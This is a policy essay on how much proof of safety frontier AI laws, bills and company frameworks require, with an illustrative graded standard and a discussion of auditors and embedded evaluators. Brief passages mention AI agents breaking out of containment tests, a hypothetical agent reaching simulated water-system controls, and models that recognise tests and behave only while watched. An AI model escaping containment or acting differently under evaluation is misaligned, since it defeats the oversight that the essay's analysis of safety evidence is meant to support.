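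Public support is a separate condition that no safety case can satisfy. Voters could reject a system that everyone agreed was safe, perhaps because they didn't want machines to take over most work. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until certain things about it had been proved, while only 5% supported the present fast, unregulated development.

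### People who want a pause

Others describe the same restriction as a pause that ends when the evidence is good enough. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international treaties and found several tiered ones. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would have an international laboratory develop systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level until there were adequate ways to control such systems. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty instead forbids any training run above $2.5\times10^{25}$ operations and includes no safety condition for lifting the ban.

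Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal is milder. Above a threshold of computation, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This seems to let work continue until an institute objects, so when there is real doubt it could allow work that Cass-Beggs's top tier would block. In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior AI staff made an even milder request, asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" development, Democracy Now! reported.

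### The objection that the test hides a choice

One can oppose an unreachable standard without opposing a ban. If officials know that every system will fail the standard, they have already decided to forbid these systems, and presenting the decision as a technical test spares them from defending it. In *Addington*, the US Supreme Court declined to require a standard that it thought psychiatric evidence could rarely meet. A legislature might reasonably set an unreachable standard for extinction risks, but it should acknowledge that the standard is a ban.

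Scientists can also hide a choice to accept a risk. Kent complained that physicists selected by the laboratories had decided for everyone else how much risk of destroying the Earth was acceptable. He wanted people to agree on limits well before any experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment.

An unreachable standard also encourages evasion. A developer that can't prove its system safe has a strong incentive to argue that the system is too weak for the standard to apply. It can also exploit unclear definitions. Lorica asks whether a pause on self-improving AI would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best result. An explicit ban would have this problem too, but its drafters would at least have to define what they were forbidding.

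### Whether strict standards produce the methods to meet them

Kent expected critics to call strict limits "impossibly Utopian". He replied that physicists could almost certainly have tightened their risk bounds for RHIC with more theory and cautious preliminary experiments if anyone had taken the problem seriously.

Aviation is often cited in support of this reply, but supports it only partly. The one-in-a-billion target required new aircraft only to match the existing accident record, not to far exceed what engineers had already achieved. Regulators accepted careful development methods for software because nobody could measure such a low failure rate. Airlines also kept flying throughout, and investigators learned from the crashes, whereas nobody could learn from an extinction.

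The colliders are a better example. Public worry, without any formal standard, led physicists to produce several safety reviews and to find and repair gaps in them within about ten years. But the physicists could draw on billions of years of cosmic ray collisions, and there is no comparable natural record for superintelligence. A strict standard would give AI developers a strong reason to look for new methods, but it can't ensure that such methods exist.

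### Three ways to write the rule

| | Prohibition with an exit test | Unreachable standard | Lower standard with stronger limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the public can see** | These systems are forbidden, and certain evidence would end the ban | There is a safety test, but not that every system will fail it | Some doubt remains, and certain limits are supposed to contain it |
| **Who decides** | Legislators or treaty members impose the ban, and a named body applies the exit test | Whoever chose the number, although the assessors appear to decide | A regulator, which must keep checking the limits |
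| **Likely failure** | The exit test is vague, or nobody ever applies it | Developers and officials find ways around it | The limits fail, or someone relaxes them |

The lower standard looks like a compromise, but for extinction it mostly moves the problem elsewhere. Suppose society would accept a 1 in 1 million chance of disaster and a regulator requires only 99% confidence that a system is safe. If the system is in fact unsafe, the limits on its use must keep the chance of disaster below

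$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01}=0.0001,$$

or 1 in 10,000. Someone then has to prove that the limits are that reliable against a system that may be trying to get around them. This could be feasible for a narrow system that only predicts protein structures on an isolated computer. It is much less plausible for a general agent with internet access, and AI agents have already broken out of tests that were supposed to contain them.

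For general systems that might cause extinction, an openly declared ban with a test for lifting it is therefore better than a standard of proof that cannot be met. It stops the same systems, and voters can tell who is responsible for it. Its drafters should state the acceptable risk as a number, say whether that number applies to each system or to all of them together, and leave the decision to lift the ban to people who gain nothing either way. They should also allow research on weaker systems to continue, because most of the evidence for lifting the ban would have to come from that research.

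## How AI policies, laws and bills word the evidence requirement

AI policies, laws and bills rarely state an acceptable risk as a number. Most require stronger precautions as systems become more dangerous, but few require more convincing evidence that the precautions are enough. They usually set the standard with the word "adequate", "acceptable" or "reasonable", and the developer often decides what that word means.

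### The 2024 proposals

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated". Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments therefore put the burden of proof on the company and made holding back the default. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether its risks stayed below them.

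The same month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They argued that tests can easily miss problems and that governments might not build the expertise to find them in time. They concluded that developers should "carry the burden of proof" and show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as companies do with safety cases in aviation and medical devices. They did not specify how much certainty this required.

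Early versions of SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, exempted a developer that could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. Other developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety. In August 2024, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

That change mattered because assurance is about how good the evidence is, while care is about how the developer behaves. American courts judge reasonable care partly by weighing the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of preventing it, so SB 1047 would have required more precautions against worse harms. But a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still be only 60% sure that its model was safe. The final text also prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, but the state's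 attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in risky settings, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Newsom was right that cost is a poor measure of severity, but regulating models by how they are used doesn't suit general-purpose models very well either, because the same model that drafts a customer's letters may also be able to help someone make a weapon.

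### The EU code and the state laws

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) resembles the Seoul commitments but is backed by a regulator. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if the systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". The signatory decides this itself, using its own criteria and a safety margin. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It does not need the office's approval before release.

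The code comes closer than most texts to requiring stronger evidence for more serious risks. Under its preamble, the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of detail in documents, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. This determines how thoroughly a developer must look for problems, but not how confident it must be in its conclusions. A developer could write 300 pages about biological weapons and 30 about a lesser danger, and end up 90% confident in both cases.

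California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires much less. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk, including how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before deployment. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying that it would hold companies to the commitments in their frameworks on pain of fines, and that many frontier developers already followed such practices.

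A developer could therefore write a framework that lets it release a model once it is 60% sure that the model won't help start a pandemic. If the developer publishes that rule and follows it, it is hard to see what the attorney general could sue over. The developer can also loosen a rule it finds too strict, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a conservative think tank, describes all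 three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Disclosure laws can become stricter in practice as officials decide what counts as an adequate framework. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California implements SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, relied on lawsuits. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify models, and certification would give a developer a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. Developers would not have to prove anything before release, but good evidence would reduce their legal risk afterwards. The arrangement does little about the worst harms, since a company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic whether or not it had a defence.

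### Company policies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models with High capability need these safeguards before deployment, and models with the more dangerous Critical capability also need them during development. At both levels, OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as sufficient.

Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse, the company may make it generally available only after an internal governance body finds its safety case adequate. The safety case must show that severe risks have been reduced to an "acceptable level". The policy recommends tighter security for some capabilities than for others, but it doesn't require a stronger safety case for more dangerous capabilities.

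Anthropic used to have a firmer default than either. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and promises to delay development only when, roughly, it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

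Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is reasonable, because rivals' plans do affect the net harm of proceeding. But every company in the race can make the same argument, and none can easily show that it is true. The change also made Anthropic's burden of proof much weaker. The company still writes a detailed case for each risk report, but it doesn't have to do anything in particular if the case turns out to be weak.

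OpenAI moved in the other direction later that year. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it said it had introduced safety cases and now required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. These steps fit Jeffrey's point about the doctor and the vet, because evidence that justifies internal use may not justify a public launch.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise those limits over time. A company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate.

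The proposal sets a clear default and puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it measures ability, which is only loosely connected to harm. A model could be far better than any human mathematician and pose little danger, while one that only equalled the best virologists could be very dangerous. Companies would also still need to agree on what "adequate" means and who decides.

### The FRONTIER Act

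By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its original text has the most interesting wording of the three.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. This is close to the error-cost rule. If $A$ is the anticipated benefit, $L$ the loss from a catastrophe and $q$ its probability, the mitigation is acceptable when

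$$A>qL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{A}{L}.$$

Suppose a model is expected to bring $130 billion of benefits a year but could cause a pandemic that kills a million people. US regulators value a life at around $13 million, so the loss would be $13 trillion and the yearly chance of the pandemic must be below 1%. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the chance must be below 0.1%. The permitted probability is inversely proportional to the harm, as it is on a risk-neutral FN line, so severity counts once under the bill.

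A limit of 1% a year for a million deaths would shock many people. The limit is that high partly because the definition compares the risk with all of the model's benefits, instead of only the gain from releasing it rather than holding it back. If customers could get $120 billion of the $130 billion in benefits from last year's model, the new one adds only $10 billion. The limit would then be about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,300.

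The definition also doesn't require cheap precautions once the benefits are large enough. A model with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing the smaller pandemic has an expected loss of $65 billion, so it passes easily, even if its developer refused to spend $1 billion on filters that would halve the danger. Britain's "grossly disproportionate" cost test for industrial sites would require those filters.

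Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need an outside organisation to assess whether they meet this test. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as a "risk-based system", but the duties vary with the size of the developer. Size, like tonnage under REACH, is easy to check but only roughly related to danger, so a smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not need the assessment.

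The emergency powers work quite differently. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close for that.
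2. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which expires after 90 days. A renewal needs a fresh finding.
3. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary "bears the burden of justifying the order". It can then go to court.

The burden of proof is therefore on the government, but the Secretary can act first and prove the case afterwards. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of serious harm. Under that wording, the Secretary would have to show that the risk exists now, not that an attack is about to happen, which is a lighter burden than the word "imminent" suggests. It is less clear how convincing the evidence must be. The usual standard in formal federal hearings is a preponderance of the evidence, and nothing in the summary raises or lowers it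 as the possible harm grows.

The two parts of the bill also leave a gap when a model's risks outweigh its benefits but are not imminent. The assessor would then recommend changes, but the summary mentions no automatic halt.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte is not formally on the new version, but Trahan says they are still talking. The July text would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

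### The SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before internal or external deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

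The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule needs no evidence that any particular model is dangerous, so it avoids much of the difficulty of proving safety or danger in advance.

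The strength of evidence required would depend mostly on standards that officials write later. They could scale the standard to the severity of possible harm, which Congress would probably find hard to do itself, but they could also write a weak one. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months. The main exception is the emergency power to halt a model, which Jacobs describes as a response to "a serious and immediate danger". During those 18 months, the government would mostly have to act on evidence of danger because it could not yet demand evidence of safety.

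Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer with inconclusive safety evidence would have to wait, as a drug company does. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing by December, even though Trump's June order had made the review voluntary. MONITOR would rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims, whereas SAFE would have the government test the models.

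A licensing requirement determines who must prove that a model is safe and what happens if they don't, but it doesn't set the standard of proof. Officials could license any model that is probably safe, or only those with at least a 99.99% probability of being safe.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, puts nearly all of the burden of proof on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would need to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

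*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why safety advocates were furious, and three of their complaints concern proof.

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Courts normally defer somewhat to an agency's factual findings, and often ask only whether substantial evidence supports them. Here the department would have to persuade a judge with its own detailed case, even if an evaluator had already reported an imminent risk.

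The court would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public ($B$ in the error-cost rule). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone ($H$). The thresholds account for some of $H$, since the risk must involve roughly 50 or more casualties. Above that number, though, the judge would have no reason under the bill to treat a danger to 60 million people differently from a danger to 60.

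The department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model, or for the evaluators. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson said it represented proposals the company had been making openly since June and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Those proposals included a government power to block dangerous deployments, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported at the time. After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony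 Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

A better argument for the draft than the one Anthropic gave is that an official who can stop a product by alleging a catastrophic risk can also use that power to punish a company. A judge who owes the official no deference is a good safeguard against this. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over being labelled a supply-chain risk, and Hashim thinks the draft reflects the company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. Hashim also thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

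But the July FRONTIER Act also has safeguards against abuse, including orders that expire, a hearing and an appeal to the courts. The main difference between the bills is whether the model is available during the dispute. Wrongly blocking a model would lose the developer some weeks of sales, whereas wrongly leaving it available could lead to many deaths. For the harms that both bills cover, it makes much more sense to let the government act first and have a judge review the decision soon afterwards.

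### The British committee

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps. The first is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Another is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". The two gaps are linked, because a developer can't prove that a risk is acceptable until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable.

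The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must make this decision. At present the AI Security Institute can test models only if the companies cooperate. If the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, nothing guarantees that anyone will act, so Britain lacks a default rule for such disputes as well as a threshold. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that can't be reversed, such as published weights. The distinction between reversible and irreversible releases is among the easiest in these texts to justify and to check.

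### The wording compared

| Text | Who must show it | What they must show | How convincingly | Does the proof rise with severity? | If they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Company | Severe risks are below its own thresholds | "Adequately" | No | No development or deployment "in the extreme" |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer, then the state in court | Reasonable care, and no "unreasonable risk" | "Reasonable" | Only by implication | No release |
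| EU Code (2025) | Developer | Systemic risks are acceptable | By its own criteria, with a margin | Partly: more scrutiny | It does not proceed |
| SB 53 (2025) | State | The developer broke its own framework or misled people | Enough to win a civil case | No | The model stays available |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Company | Safeguards minimise severe harm | "Sufficiently" | No, but safeguards are due earlier | No deployment, or no further development if Critical |
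| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Company | Severe risks are at an "acceptable level" | An internal body finds the case adequate | No | No general release |
| Anthropic (since February 2026) | Company | How much risk its models pose | By its own judgment | No | Delay in narrow circumstances |
| FRONTIER, July text: assessment | Very large developer, to an assessor | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Enough to "ensure" it | By implication | The assessor recommends changes |
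| FRONTIER, July text: emergency | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding | No | The order ends |
| SAFE draft (2026) | Developer | The model meets government standards | Officials would decide | It could | The Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR (2026) | Developer | Enough to win approval | Depends on the licensing rules | It could | No release |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, imminent risk of set harms | Enough to persuade a court "without deference" | No | The model stays available |

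Drafters have mostly not scaled the standard of proof to the severity of harm. Seven of the twelve rows have no link between the two, two leave the question to officials, and three have a partial or implied link. None of the company policies or adopted laws and codes gives a percentage for how sure anyone must be.

The company policies and the EU code attach stricter safeguards to higher levels of capability or risk. The American statutes and the FRONTIER Act instead mostly vary a developer's duties with its revenue, its spending or the amount of computation it uses.

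Thresholds scale the evidence to the danger, but in only one step. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for models above its capability levels and not for models below them. A model that could help someone kill 1,000 people and one that could help someone kill 100 million would both need an "adequate" case.

Some sensible reviewers probably read "adequate" as demanding more in the second case. But in *McCann* even experienced English judges could not reliably tell a heightened civil standard from the criminal one. A reviewer employed by the developer also has a reason to find the evidence adequate, and such a flexible word doesn't help them resist a colleague who wants to launch quickly.

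### One uncertain model under three texts

Suppose a developer's tests suggest, but don't prove, that its new model could help a small group make a lethal virus. Specialists disagree about the results, and overall they put the chance at 20%. If the model can help, a public release would carry a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. The overall chance of such an attack is therefore 0.2%, or 1 in 500 a year, and the expected toll is

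$$0.2\times 0.01\times 1{,}000{,}000=2{,}000$$

deaths a year. Three months of laboratory work would probably settle the question. The developer wants to release the model now.

Under the EU code, the developer must determine that the risk is acceptable before it proceeds, with a margin for tests that underestimate the model. If its criteria put a model in the dangerous tier whenever the developer can't rule out the capability, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or wait for the laboratory results. If the criteria require a demonstrated capability, the developer can put the model in the lower tier and release it, though it would have to explain to the AI Office why its margin was large enough. The burden of proof and the default both favour caution, but the developer writes the criteria and could undermine both through its choice of wording.

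Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the outside assessor acts first. If each life is valued at $13 million, the expected loss is $26 billion a year. The developer's mitigation is acceptable if the developer can persuade the assessor that the model's benefits will exceed that amount. The assessor might still decide that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would then have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

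A yearly chance of 1 in 500 seems large enough to call "material", given that Justice Stevens thought a reasonable person might call a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant. Under the bill, the Secretary could stop the release at once for 45 days, and for another 90 after a written finding, which is enough time for the laboratory work. If the results were still inconclusive after those 135 days, the Secretary would have to make a fresh finding or allow the release.

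Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the Commerce Department has to act, and the developer can release the model while the department prepares its case. About 500 deaths are expected in three months. If the developer publishes the weights during that time, the department would achieve very little by winning in court later.

The department might also lose because of how the judge frames the question. A judge who first asks whether the model can help make the virus will find that it probably can't, since the chance is only 20%. Courts usually treat a fact that is probably false as false, so the judge may conclude there is no risk to consider. A judge who instead asks whether the release creates a foreseeable risk of mass death could find a 1 in 500 chance every year from the same evidence and grant the order, provided that such a risk counts as imminent. The drafters could prevent the first reading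 by telling the court to ask whether the chance of the harm is above a stated figure, set lower for worse harms.

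## Stating a graded standard that auditors can check

A regulator who wanted stronger evidence for worse harms would have to write a requirement that developers could follow and outsiders could check. The standard below is an illustration, and no government or company has proposed it. It applies to each hazard pathway separately, so one model can have hazards in all three classes.

### An illustrative standard

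The claim in every class is that, under the stated terms of access and with the tools users are likely to add, the system will not make this harm materially more likely than existing tools do. Before testing, the developer must write down what "materially" means and which results would show the claim is false.

| | Class 1: recoverable | Class 2: serious | Class 3: mass harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst credible harm** | Losses that victims can mostly reverse or the developer can repay | Up to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a year | Anything worse |
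| **Confidence required** | 75% | 99% | 99.99% |
| **Evidence** | Realistic trials with customers' usual tools | Also tests after training the model for the task, outsiders' attacks on the safeguards, and logs showing that the safeguards run | Also a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and records from training and internal use |
| **Reviewer** | Staff outside the product team | An outside auditor whom the regulator picks | Two outside teams whom the regulator picks and who work separately |
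| **Default** | A small trial only | Access stays as it was | Nobody uses the system except to test it in isolation |
| **What reopens the decision** | More failures than the developer claimed | New tools, more training, wider access or an incident | Also a serious new objection from either team, or the passing of six months |

The error-cost rule requires 75%, 99% and 99.99% confidence when a mistaken approval is 3, 99 and 9,999 times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Severity counts only once, because it raises the required confidence but does not change the claim. Nobody can measure 99.99% confidence in a claim about a pandemic, so reviewers use the figure to judge how much doubt to tolerate, and the auditor checks the evidence, much as an aviation regulator does with software.

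Class 3 is very broad. A real standard would need to divide it, because a system that could kill 60 million people should require stronger proof than one that could kill 60. Systems that might cause extinction would be better handled by an open prohibition with a test for lifting it.

Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to be a flexible argument about one system, revised as the system changes. A list of required evidence does tempt developers to supply what is listed and stop thinking. But without a list, developers and reviewers have only the word "adequate" to judge a case by. The list should probably be a minimum, with the auditor free to reject a case that contains everything on it.

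### A model whose hazard moves up a class

Suppose a developer wants to sell Heron, an imaginary agent that writes and runs software, to 200 vetted companies.

Heron might corrupt customers' files, which is a Class 1 hazard. The developer has said that lasting damage in 1% of tasks would be material. About 140 trials without lasting damage would support the claim, at 75% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Heron completes 400 trials on copies of real files without causing lasting damage.

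Heron might also help someone start a pandemic, a Class 3 harm. The developer left virology papers out of the training data, and Heron fails basic laboratory questions even after training on them. The second argument is that filters block biological requests. Both outside teams accept the claim, mostly because Heron is so bad at biology.

Hacking starts in Class 2 because Heron sometimes gets into one company's office network in tests, and the worst credible result is a crippled business. The developer knows and monitors all 200 customers, so the auditor is 99.5% sure of the claim and approves the release.

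Three months later, the developer adds software that lets many copies of Heron work together. This software counts as a new tool, so the decision must be reconsidered. In 6 of 20 new tests, the copies reach the pump controls of a simulated water company, and hundreds of real water companies use the same control software. An attacker could now cut off or poison the water in many cities, so the hazard moves to Class 3.

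The permitted doubt falls from 1% to 0.01%. Even if the auditor were still 99.5% sure, the remaining doubt would be 50 times too large, and the new results should make the auditor less sure. The developer therefore has to withdraw the new software. The developer may also lose the original approval, because the claim covers tools that customers are likely to add, and some customers could write similar software themselves.

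### What an auditor can check

Auditors can most easily check whether the developer ran its tests as described. They can compare the report with the logs, confirm which model, filters and tools the testers used, and count all the attempts. If they pick 300 test records at random and find no errors in how the developer reported them, they can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all the records were misreported. The $3/n$ rule works well here because checking a record doesn't change it, whereas a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

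Even a careful developer makes such mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An auditor also has to check that the testers used the right system. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned that a weaker model with better surrounding software could outperform a stronger one.

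Checking that an argument is complete is harder. METR noticed that Anthropic's argument had left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the safety case with earlier ones, public lists of hazards and the developer's incident records, but can't certify that the case covers every pathway to harm.

If the developer appoints challengers to look for flaws, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, an auditor can read their objections and check whether each one got a reply, what evidence supported the reply and whether the challenger accepted it. Someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a reply is right.

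The last check is whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. So an auditor should report separately on whether the claim is probably true and whether the developer's case supports it. Under the illustrative standard, the developer would have to add the missing evidence to its case and resubmit, even if everyone already agreed with the conclusion. This would leave a record of the facts the decision depends on, which people will need if one of them changes.

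All four checks could go well for a dangerous system. A model that recognised every test and behaved itself would leave perfect logs.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have two grades for how sure an auditor is, and international standards define both, including ISAE 3000 for general assurance work and ISSA 5000 for sustainability reports.

For limited assurance, the auditor mainly questions staff and looks for figures that don't fit, then concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor also tests the company's controls, traces samples back to the original documents and asks outsiders such as banks for confirmation, then concludes that the report is right in all material respects. Listed companies' annual accounts normally need reasonable assurance, while the EU's sustainability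 reporting law requires only limited assurance.

An AI regulator could use the same grades, with limited assurance for any Class 1 case it wanted an outsider to examine and reasonable assurance for Class 2. The wording of a limited-assurance opinion, "nothing has come to our attention," would help readers because it accurately describes a fairly light review. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument was also fairly light, and newspapers could easily present it as a full audit.

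Auditors plan their work with a simple formula:

$$\text{audit risk}=\text{inherent risk}\times\text{control risk}\times\text{detection risk}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a draft safety case contains a serious error, a 40% chance that the developer's own checks miss it, and a 25% chance that the auditor then misses it. The chance that the final safety case contains a serious error is 5%, a common planning figure for reasonable assurance.

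That is too high for Class 3. If 1 in 50 of the cases with surviving errors concerned an unsafe system, those errors would add 0.1% of doubt, ten times the whole allowance. A second team that independently missed only one in ten of the surviving errors would cut this to 0.01%, which would still use up the allowance and leave none for doubt about the model itself. Class 3 therefore requires two teams, and even two may not be enough.

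Accountants' opinions also cover less than people tend to assume. A clean opinion means the accounts describe the company fairly, but the company can still go bankrupt.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers during internal use and weaknesses in the developer's monitoring. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises.

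Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms vary considerably, judging by the evaluators' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

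| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto, but Anthropic can redact preset categories of information and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
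| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The insides of models during training | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

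In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

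OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz takes what seems a fair view, that people should welcome the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but still point out that it falls short of Altman's promise.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the access that Class 3 would need. But neither company has given an evaluator the power to stop a release, so the developer can go ahead even if the evaluators report that its case is too weak.

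### Rules for hiring and registering auditors

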